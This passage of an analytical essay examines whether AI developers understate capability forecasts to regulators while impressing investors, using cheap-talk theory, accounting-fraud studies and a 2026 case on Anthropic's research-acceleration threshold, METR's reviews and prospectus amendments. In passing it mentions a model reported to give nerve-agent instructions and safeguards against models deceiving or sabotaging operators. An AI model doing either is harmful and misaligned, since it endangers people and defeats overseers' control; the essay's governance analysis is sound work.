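For public works, there is much less evidence that stronger incentives bring larger errors. Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not measure what each promoter stood to gain, and their only hint of a link is the comparison between roads and rail.

An AI regulator could test for the pattern the bank studies found by checking whether a developer's forecasts fall when compliance would hurt it most, such as when it is short of money or behind a rival. But the German study had almost 300,000 loan records, and AI developers make far too few forecasts for a test like that.

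## Telling regulators and investors different things

The German banks reported new borrowers as safe but charged them the interest rates of risky ones. They could do both because supervisors saw the risk estimates but not the rates. An AI developer would like to be able to do the same, telling a regulator that its next model will probably fall short of a threshold while telling investors that the model will be extraordinary.

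Suppose, as before, that compliance costs $50 million and that a bold claim brings in $80 million from investors. Leaving fines aside, a developer that can keep the two audiences apart gets the $80 million and avoids the $50 million. It would give regulators a low forecast and investors a high one, so people who expect low forecasts and people who expect high ones would both be partly right. A developer that has to tell everyone the same thing gains only $30 million by sounding bold, and if the bold claim were worth only $30 million, that developer would do better by sounding modest. So we need to know whether the two audiences hear the same forecast before we ask which way forecasts lean.

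### A payoff table for two audiences

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to make, can't be verified and doesn't bind the speaker. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Farrell and Gibbons worked out when such statements are believable if two listeners will act on them.

To apply their model here, suppose a developer knows whether its next AI system will be strong enough to cross a threshold. The regulator wants to impose duties only if the system is strong, and investors want to pay extra only if it is. The table uses invented figures to show what the developer gains or loses, in millions of dollars, when an audience believes the system is strong.

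| Who believes the model is strong | If it is strong | If it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | +80 | +30 |
| Regulator | −50 | −50 |
| Both | +30 | −20 |

A false boast is worth less than a true one because investors will see the finished model and the share price will fall back.

The developer saves $50 million by telling the regulator in a private meeting that its model is weak, whether or not that is true. The regulator knows this, so it learns nothing from the meeting. Investors also learn nothing from a private meeting, because the developer always tells them its model is strong. But if the developer has to make one announcement to both, it gains $30 million by calling a strong model strong and would lose $20 million by calling a weak model strong. It does best by telling the truth in either case, so both audiences can believe the announcement.

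Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants credit-rating agencies to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not. Neither audience should believe what the firm tells it privately, but both may be able to believe what the firm tells them together, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

Opposing pressures from the two audiences make an announcement informative only if the "both" row is positive for a strong model and negative for a weak one. If a false boast were worth $60 million, a developer with a weak model would gain $10 million by claiming it was strong, so the announcement would not distinguish strong models from weak ones. If a true boast were worth only $40 million, every developer would claim to have a weak model. Liability for misleading investors helps because it lowers the value of a false boast.

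Adding a second audience can also make a developer's claims less reliable. Suppose a regulator helps developers of strong models protect them from theft, and that this help is worth $10 million more than the regulator's duties cost. A developer with a weak model has no use for the help, so it would lose $50 million by accepting the duties. If only the regulator is listening, both kinds of developer tell the truth. Now suppose investors are listening too, and will pay $80 million to a developer that claims to have a strong model, whether or not the claim is true. A developer with a weak model then gains $30 million by lying, so the regulator can't rely on the claim. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and suggest it may be why people write letters of recommendation in private. It is also the best argument for letting developers file with regulators confidentially.

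Farrell and Gibbons prove that a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private will also be honest with both in public, though the reverse isn't true. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (2011) reports a similar result for a more general model. Some laboratory evidence suggests that people behave roughly this way. In Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, volunteers playing a game of this kind passed on more information when the payoffs made honesty worthwhile, and adding a second audience changed what they told the first.

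Unlike cheap talk, a forecast that triggers duties can benefit the developer even if nobody believes it. A regulator who hears "weak" from every developer can ignore the statement. But if the duties start only when a developer declares that it expects to cross the capability threshold, a low private forecast still keeps them from starting. Farrell and Gibbons make a similar point about tax, which depends directly on the profit a firm reports and not just on what the tax office believes.

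### When raising money makes a firm honest

Farrell and Gibbons take the payoffs as given. Gigler (1994), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures*, derived them from a model of a firm that is selling shares while competing with a rival. The firm knows how strong demand for its product will be. If investors think demand is high, they accept a smaller share of the firm for their money. But if the rival thinks demand is high, it produces more, which reduces the firm's profit. Gigler showed that this harm, which earlier theories had treated as a reason for firms to keep quiet, can also make what they say believable.

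Raghunandan (2015) sets out the equations in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*. To apply them to a small example, suppose demand is either 12 or 9, and the price is demand minus the number of units the two firms make together. A rival makes 4 units if it believes demand is 12 and 3 units if it believes demand is 9.

Suppose demand is actually 12 and the firm wants to raise $4 million. If it tells the truth, it earns $16 million, investors take a quarter of the firm, and the existing owners keep $12 million. If it claims demand is 9, the rival holds back and the firm earns $20.25 million. But investors expect profits of only $9 million, so they want four-ninths of the firm, and the owners keep $11.25 million, slightly less than if the firm had told the truth.

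The table shows what the owners keep, in millions of dollars, for three sizes of share sale.

| Money raised | High demand, truth | High demand, claims low | Low demand, truth | Low demand, claims high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 3.1 |

A firm that raises $1 million always claims that demand is low, one that raises $8 million always claims that it is high, and only the firm in between tells the truth. Gigler's general result is similar, in that public statements are informative only if the firm needs a moderate amount of money. In his model, demand can take any value in a range, and even a firm in the middle can't credibly give an exact figure, because it would gain by misstating it slightly. It can credibly say only that demand lies within some band.

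A later paper, *Disclosure-Disciplining Mechanisms*, also finds that a firm's statements can be truthful when the two pulls balance. It adds that the threat of shareholder lawsuits makes such statements more credible only in some circumstances.

On this account, the incentives to overstate and understate are probably not evenly balanced for the largest AI developers. The sum Anthropic hoped to raise from its share sale was over a thousand times the compliance cost in the running example. A developer in that position would probably err on the high side if it had to give everyone the same forecast. The incentives would be closer to balanced if duties could delay an important model by several months, which might cost billions, or if the developer were smaller and had already raised its money.

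### One set of accounts for two readers

Company accounts are a good test of this, because investors and government officials often rely on the same reported profit. Even legal accounting choices can suit one reader at the expense of the other. Suppose a shop buys one lamp for $10, later buys an identical one for $15, and sells one of them for $20. If it counts the older lamp as sold, its profit is $10. If it counts the newer one, its profit is $5 and its tax is lower. Farrell and Gibbons recall that many economists were puzzled when firms kept using the first method during the inflation of the 1970s, because it meant paying more tax. The firms may have wanted investors to see the higher profit.

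Firms seeking protection from imports instead have an incentive to report low profits, which help to show American trade officials that foreign competition has injured the industry. Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, studied firms during investigations of such injury by the US International Trade Commission. She found that managers used accruals to lower their firms' reported income, and did so most in the year the commission completed its investigation. Accruals are accounting entries that move income or costs from one year to another without any cash changing hands, such as writing off old stock this year instead of next.

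Researchers later found the same behaviour in Europe, where the authorities compare an industry's recent profits with its profits before the cheap imports arrived. Michael Welker, an accounting professor, described early results in QSB Insight's *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*. In the earlier period, reported profits were higher than the firms' sales and cash flows could explain, by about 1% of assets, and in the later period they were lower by about the same amount. For a firm with €100 million of assets, a real fall in profit from €8 million to €6 million would be reported as a fall from €9 million to €5 million.

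Firms that ask for tariffs are often in real trouble, and a statistical model may misclassify some of that trouble as manipulation. But Welker also said that reported profits were too high when officials reviewed after five years whether to keep a tariff, a point at which firms want to show that the tariff is helping. Trouble that the model misses can't easily explain errors that change direction with the firm's interests.

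The most useful finding for AI concerns firms whose regulators and investors see the same accounts. *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe* (Godsell, Welker and Zhang, 2017) found that companies listed on the stock market understated their profits less than private companies did, presumably because a low figure would hurt their share price. Firms also understated less when they were raising money from shareholders or lenders. As the theory predicts, the incentive to look profitable to investors partly offset the incentive to look unprofitable to regulators.

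Godsell and colleagues found that firms understated their profits less when many of them joined the same complaint, probably because each firm would get only part of the benefit. An AI developer's forecast mainly affects its own obligations, so the developer would keep most of the benefit of understating it.

### Paying tax on profits that did not exist

Other firms have paid tax on false profits to keep their tax filings consistent with what they told investors. Merle Erickson, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew studied 27 companies that the SEC accused of accounting fraud between 1996 and 2002 and that later corrected their accounts. According to Chicago Booth's *How Much Are Nonexistent Earnings Worth?*, the companies had paid about $320 million in income tax on about $3.36 billion of profit that they never made. On average, they paid 11 cents in tax for each false dollar.

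Material Sciences, one of the 27, overstated its 1996 profit by $5.6 million and paid nearly $2.2 million in extra tax as a result, about 39 cents per overstated dollar. Other companies paid far less because they left some of the false profit off their tax returns or used past losses to cancel the tax.

A company can legally report different profits to investors and to the tax office because the rules differ. But it has to explain the gap in its public accounts and file a schedule with its tax return that reconciles the two figures. If a company falsely told investors it had earned an extra $100 million and left the sum off its tax return, analysts and tax officials might well ask why. If it paid tax on the sum, they would have no reason to ask, because tax officials don't usually investigate people who pay too much.

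The firms seeking tariffs tended to understate their earnings and the fraudulent firms tended to overstate them because different readers mattered more to each. A firm that wins a tariff is protected from foreign competitors for five years, and if it isn't listed, it has no share price for a bad year to hurt. The executives accused of fraud could often sell shares or exercise options while the price was high, and the company paid the tax on the overstated earnings. Both groups accepted an unwelcome effect on the other reader because the gain was larger.

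Both studies chose firms with an unusually strong motive. The fraud study covers only companies accused of inflating their profits, so it can't show that companies generally overstate them. But it does show that making a firm report the same figure to two audiences doesn't make the figure accurate. Some members of Congress had proposed bringing tax and accounting rules closer together, partly to discourage inflated profits. Erickson and his colleagues doubted that this would work, because the companies they studied had already been willing to pay tax on inflated profits.

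### Who sees which AI statement

AI developers describe their models' capabilities in many documents, and only some of these reach both investors and AI regulators.

| Statement | Can investors read it? | Can AI regulators read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus and later reports to shareholders | Yes | Yes |
| Launch announcements and system cards | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety frameworks and risk reports | Yes, except redacted passages | Yes, and the EU AI Office gets signatories' frameworks unredacted |
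| Summaries of internal-use risk for California's emergency office | No | Only California |
| Notices and model reports to the EU AI Office | No | Only the EU |
| Private fundraising pitches | Only those invited | No |

A developer can therefore hide a modest forecast from investors by filing it confidentially with regulators, but any official who receives it can download the developer's bolder prospectus and look for contradictions. In this respect regulators are better placed than the German bank supervisors.

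A developer that raises money privately can more easily tell regulators and investors different things, since no AI regulator attends its meetings with investors. When a company sells shares to the public, more of what it tells investors becomes visible, but the sums involved also give it a stronger reason to make bold forecasts.

There is little sign that any regulator routinely makes the comparison. Ziosi describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. An official could use that power to compare a confidential summary with a prospectus, but neither SB 53 nor European law requires it.

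The SEC does check some claims. Anthropic sent it a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026, nearly five months before the public filing. During such a review, SEC staff may ask a company to substantiate its business claims or say more about its risks, according to the National Law Review (2026). But the SEC protects investors, so its staff have no particular reason to look for a forecast that is too low. They also don't normally receive what the company files with regulators in California or the EU. If the company said in its prospectus that the next model would transform software, and in its California summary that the model posed little risk, each office might find its own document acceptable, the same problem the FAA's offices had with the 737 MAX.

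Even an official who has a company's statements to both regulators and investors could have trouble proving that they conflict. A company might tell California that its next model is unlikely to cross a threshold, and tell investors that its models will automate most software work within three years. Both could be true if the model after next crosses the threshold. Investors and regulators also care about different capabilities, so the two documents may hardly overlap. AI developers don't have to file anything like the tax schedule on which companies explain the difference between the income they report to shareholders and the income they report to the tax authority.

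A contradiction would be easier to spot if a provider asked the European Commission to exempt a model on the grounds that it will be relatively weak while its sales team told customers that the same model leads the field. Both claims would be about the same model at the same time, so the Commission would have an obvious reason to question the provider.

### "May" and "plausible"

A developer can also give both audiences the same document and let each read it differently. Farrell and Gibbons show why it might want to, using the example of a boss with two employees and one promotion to offer. If the boss says who will get it, the other employee leaves, but if the boss stays vague, both may stay in the hope of being chosen.

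An AI developer can have the same reason to be vague. Suppose the regulator and investors both think there is a 40% chance that the next model is strong. The regulator will act only if the chance is above 50%, while investors will pay extra if it is above 25%. In the first payoff table, a developer with a strong model makes $30 million by announcing the truth, but $80 million by staying vague and leaving both estimates at 40%. A developer with a weak model makes $30 million by staying vague and nothing by being candid. Both developers prefer to be vague, even though the audiences would have believed an honest public announcement.

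The words "may" and "plausible" let a developer give investors and regulators different impressions with the same sentence. "It is plausible that our next model will substantially accelerate research" is true whether the company's forecasters put the chance at 15% or 85%. Investors can take it as a promise of growth. If a rule applies when a developer "expects" to cross a threshold, the company's lawyers can point out that the sentence doesn't state an expectation.

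Anthropic's prospectus contains many general warnings about AI capabilities. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the warning that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes another, that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". An investor could read the second as a reason to worry about lawsuits or as a sign that the technology is improving very quickly. A regulator could not learn from either warning whether Anthropic expects its next model to progress that far.

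Lawyers use words like "may" in the risk factors of almost every company, partly because a precise number that turns out wrong can bring a lawsuit. Forecasters also say "may" when they are unsure. The wording therefore doesn't show that Anthropic chose it to please two audiences.

Gigler's result is another reason not to treat all imprecision as evasion, since a firm with two audiences may be unable to say anything credible that is more exact than a range. But a range can still turn out to be wrong, as when a company forecasts a score between 60% and 75% on a hacking test and the model scores 85%, whereas a company that says only that the model "may" show advanced hacking ability can't be wrong. The European code of practice asks for estimates that are closer to a range, but signatories give them to the AI Office in confidence, so investors can't compare them with the prospectus.

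## What AI developers' own record shows

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. In November it told investors that it had met its safety threshold, which is defined by a speedup of a factor of 2. No other AI developer has left as full a record of judging itself against its own threshold, partly because METR, the nonprofit evaluator, saw some of the private figures.

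### The August estimate

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as low. It also had to judge whether the pace of progress had doubled, which is the research threshold in its safety policy. The policy uses two baselines, the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help.

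In the public version, Anthropic relied on leading indicators, which move before the scores of finished models do, and put the acceleration below 2. According to Zinner, the company was also fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it thought its models were a key reason the speed-up had lasted.

Anthropic could not settle the question by testing its models on research tasks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best tests of this kind had saturated, meaning the models already did so well that the tests could no longer measure improvement. Anthropic therefore had to judge from trends.

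The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also told readers of the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

METR calculated from the private report that one of the leading indicators implied progress at 1.97 times the ordinary rate. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

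In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It still thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. An Associated Press story carried by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

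Those positions are compatible. Suppose the best estimate is 1.97 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure). The chance that the true factor is above 2 is then about 46%, though it might be nearer 35% or 40% if the estimate is more likely too high than too low. A researcher could honestly lean toward "not crossed" at those odds, but someone who read only the public report would probably have put the chance much lower.

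### What METR found by October

METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews with staff. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose answers can be graded. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

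The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimates that the index began rising 1.9 times as fast as before, for example by 19 points a year instead of 10. The statistical interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models had also improved fairly slowly before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

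METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part a year earlier. The threshold requires AI to account for a substantial part, so AI's share matters as much as the total speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on that share.

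Staff were much more confident that AI made them personally faster. In informal polls on the company's Slack, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as they would have been without AI. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Anthropic had also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming that the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disputed this conclusion.

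Even if he was right, Anthropic might not have met the threshold, because its policy distinguishes doubling researchers' productivity from doubling the pace of progress. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for chips to run them, and all ten may fail.

We can't tell from METR's autumn findings whether the August report was wrong when Anthropic wrote it. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's data include three unreleased models, whose training ended in July, between August and September, and between September and October. The last two were therefore unfinished on 15 July. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic therefore had weaker evidence of a doubling in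 the summer than METR had in the autumn.

### Three versions of a prospectus

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. In its first public filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened. On 2 November it amended the passage to admit that this had already occurred, and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

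Zinner reports that on 10 November investors were told in a second amendment that Anthropic had met the threshold. The company based this judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had seen its current models do.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is dated the day before. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers.

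| Date in 2026 | Source | Position on the research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report | Acceleration below 2 as of 15 July |
| 14 August | Anthropic's private version | Probably just below 2, plausibly above |
| 2 November | First prospectus amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Plausibly crossed by 15 July |
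| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met it, with some uncertainty |
| 10 November | Second prospectus amendment | Met, on expectations for future models |

The last two rows can both be true, because the system card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the whole company's pace. But the second amendment dropped an earlier sentence that said Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. An investor who read only the prospectus could easily have concluded that a model had crossed it.

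The determination is the clearest case so far of a developer's own forecast triggering its own commitments. Outsiders can't check the forecast because Anthropic did not name the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them, or give a date. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing some material, including forecasts of future models' metrics.

In a 5 November statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, wrote that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the policy. When Zinner checked Anthropic's newsroom and policy page on 12 November, he found neither that report nor a separate announcement of the determination. The report was not yet late, but for that week the main public explanation was a paragraph in a share prospectus.

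### Why the public figure was low

The August wording is what one would expect from a developer that understates near a threshold. Anthropic's staff had written both that the factor was probably below 2 and that it was plausibly above 2. The company published only the first, more reassuring statement, which it could do without lying. If it had published "about 2", people would have asked three months earlier whether its plans for tighter monitoring and security should begin. Anthropic has not said what those plans cost, so outsiders can't estimate how much the delay was worth to it.

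But Anthropic also gave METR the private version and let it publish both the 1.97 figure and the criticism. A company determined to hide how close it was could have done so more easily. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with disclosing a lot of new information it did not have to reveal, some of it rather alarming.

Anthropic says it redacted details because they could help other developers go faster. That plausibly explains why it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, since a rival would like to know which training methods were improving fastest. It does not explain the August wording well, because "roughly two" reveals no more about methods than "less than two" does. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

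Honest uncertainty explains the underlying estimate well. The plausible range was wide, AI's share of the speed-up was disputed, and METR changed its view of what might slow further progress several times as it received more information. Even METR's staff disagreed about the threshold, and one of them, Ajeya Cotra, read the November assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. But uncertainty doesn't explain why the public version sounded more certain than the private one.

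Anthropic also admitted on 2 November that it had previously noticed accelerations only after they occurred. A lagging method gives estimates that are too low whenever progress speeds up, even if no one intends it. Once the company knew this, continuing to report the method's figures unadjusted would have been understating. Eight days after the admission, it declared the threshold met.

The share offering may have given Anthropic two reasons to make that declaration. Investors might pay more for a company whose research is accelerating. And since buyers can sue over a misleading prospectus without proving intent, Anthropic's lawyers would have been nervous about leaving the October text unchanged when METR was about to call the August report an understatement. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's work before publication, so it presumably knew much of what METR would publish when it filed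 the first amendment.

The legal motive seems more likely to me than the promotional one, because a company hoping to impress the public would not normally confine the news to an amended filing.

 

Investors do read amended filings, though, and Anthropic had already publicised a more striking figure. In September it announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports. That index measures AI's share of the work, not how fast capabilities improve, so it did not contradict the August report. But for two months the public had both this figure and a modest one about the threshold.

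### METR's earlier review

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR criticized the strength of the evidence, including a staff survey, not how Anthropic had presented it. METR published two versions of the review in May, the second of which accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

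METR found Anthropic's public case too reassuring in both reviews. In February, Anthropic had too little evidence for its conclusion, which could happen to any company that writes a safety argument in a hurry. In August, Anthropic had contrary evidence but described it to the public in milder terms. The August case is more worrying for a regulator, because only someone with the private report could have noticed the difference.

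Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review of another part of the August report, or redacted any of it, but did neither. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies do give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

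### Labels that decide which duties apply

A developer can also avoid a duty by putting a model in a category the duty doesn't cover. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model aimed at software developers, without a system card. OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, since it already offered models that were better at hard reasoning. But no outside rule defined "frontier", so the company decided both what the word meant and whether it applied. California's SB 53 now leaves developers less discretion by tying the transparency report to training compute. The law might still not have covered GPT-4.1, which may have used less compute than the threshold.

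Other developers have published nothing. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety information, and that testers then found it would give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents. Because xAI gave no forecast for Grok 4, it can't be accused of giving a low one. Any tally of misleading statements will therefore count most against the companies that publish the most.

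The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, is closer to a legal test. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity risk as a precaution. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of violating SB 53. The group argued that OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards to stop a High model from deceiving its operators or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

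OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law.

The campaign group's allegation is unproven, and OpenAI's reading may be what the framework's drafters meant. Still, the case shows that a legal duty can depend on a judgement about a model's capabilities. There is no agreed test for whether a model can work independently over long periods, so a regulator would have to decide what the framework means and then whether a judgement by OpenAI's own staff was reasonable.

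### Thresholds that moved

Suppose a company's forecasters expect its next model to score 75% on a hacking test, and the company's duties begin at 70%. The company could avoid those duties by publishing a forecast of 68% or by raising the threshold to 80%. Raising the threshold involves no misstatement, but the public can see the change by comparing the old policy with the new one.

Comparing versions of a developer's safety policy can take some effort. When Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define the next safety level in advance, the main version history on its website did not flag the change. Obsolete found a discussion of the change in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page.

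Anthropic made a larger change in its February 2026 policy, which, as the company's critic Nathan Calvin points out, abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objects that a separate "frontier compliance framework" is weaker and has no binding provisions on the internal use of models. That matters because SB 53 enforces the framework that a company publishes under the Act, even if the company has a more ambitious policy.

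In a reply that Zvi reproduces, Dario Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also lists decisions that cost the company money. For example, he says Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, and so probably gave up much of a several-month lead. This is his own account, but the dates support the delay.

The February rewrite makes the November determination harder to interpret. In the earlier model, a developer is more willing to declare when the consequences are lighter. If crossing the threshold had still obliged Anthropic to stop, a declaration might have lost it billions of dollars and its place in the race. Under the new policy, a declaration required monitoring, security work and reports. So the determination is decent evidence that Anthropic will declare when the duties are moderate, but weak evidence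 of what it would have done under the old policy. Lighter duties may lead to more candid forecasts, though each forecast then gives the public less protection.

Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated research among the revisions since its previous report, along with one for new biological and chemical weapons. A company has good reasons to revise a threshold as its models approach it, because early definitions are vague and tests saturate. But a developer that wanted to avoid crossing a threshold would revise it at the same point, so the timing doesn't show which motive applied. The change also means that Anthropic's February and August judgements aren't directly comparable, because the company measured them against different definitions.

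### How many forecasts anyone can score

Most of this record is judgements about models that already existed. The August estimate described past progress, OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.3-Codex described a finished model, and the GPT-4.1 case concerned how a model was labelled. Developers also gave precautionary ratings, such as those for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, after testing. The table lists the statements that come closest to forecasts.

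| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, after Claude Sonnet 3.7: later models may soon be near or over the biological threshold | Roughly right, since Anthropic could not rule out a crossing for Opus 4 |
| Anthropic, 2 November 2026: it "may imminently meet" the research threshold | Anthropic itself declared the threshold met eight days later |
| Anthropic, 10 November 2026: future models will bring the required acceleration | Unscorable without a date, a size or a named model |
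| OpenAI: an AI researcher by March 2028 | Scorable in 2028, if OpenAI defines the term clearly enough |

At most two of these forecasts have an outcome, and neither forecast was too low. The same company made both and judged their outcomes, and the second covered only eight days. OpenAI's is as much a target as a forecast, and it does not trigger any obligation.

Two cases are too few to show a bias. Developers may well have made dozens of precise forecasts internally, with scaling curves and dates, but they have published almost none of them.

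Forecasts by outsiders offer a partial substitute, because outsiders don't pay for a developer's safeguards. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, likewise reports that METR's findings changed the minds of some experts who had thought such a speed-up was further off. These outsiders still guessed low, by more than Anthropic did in August.
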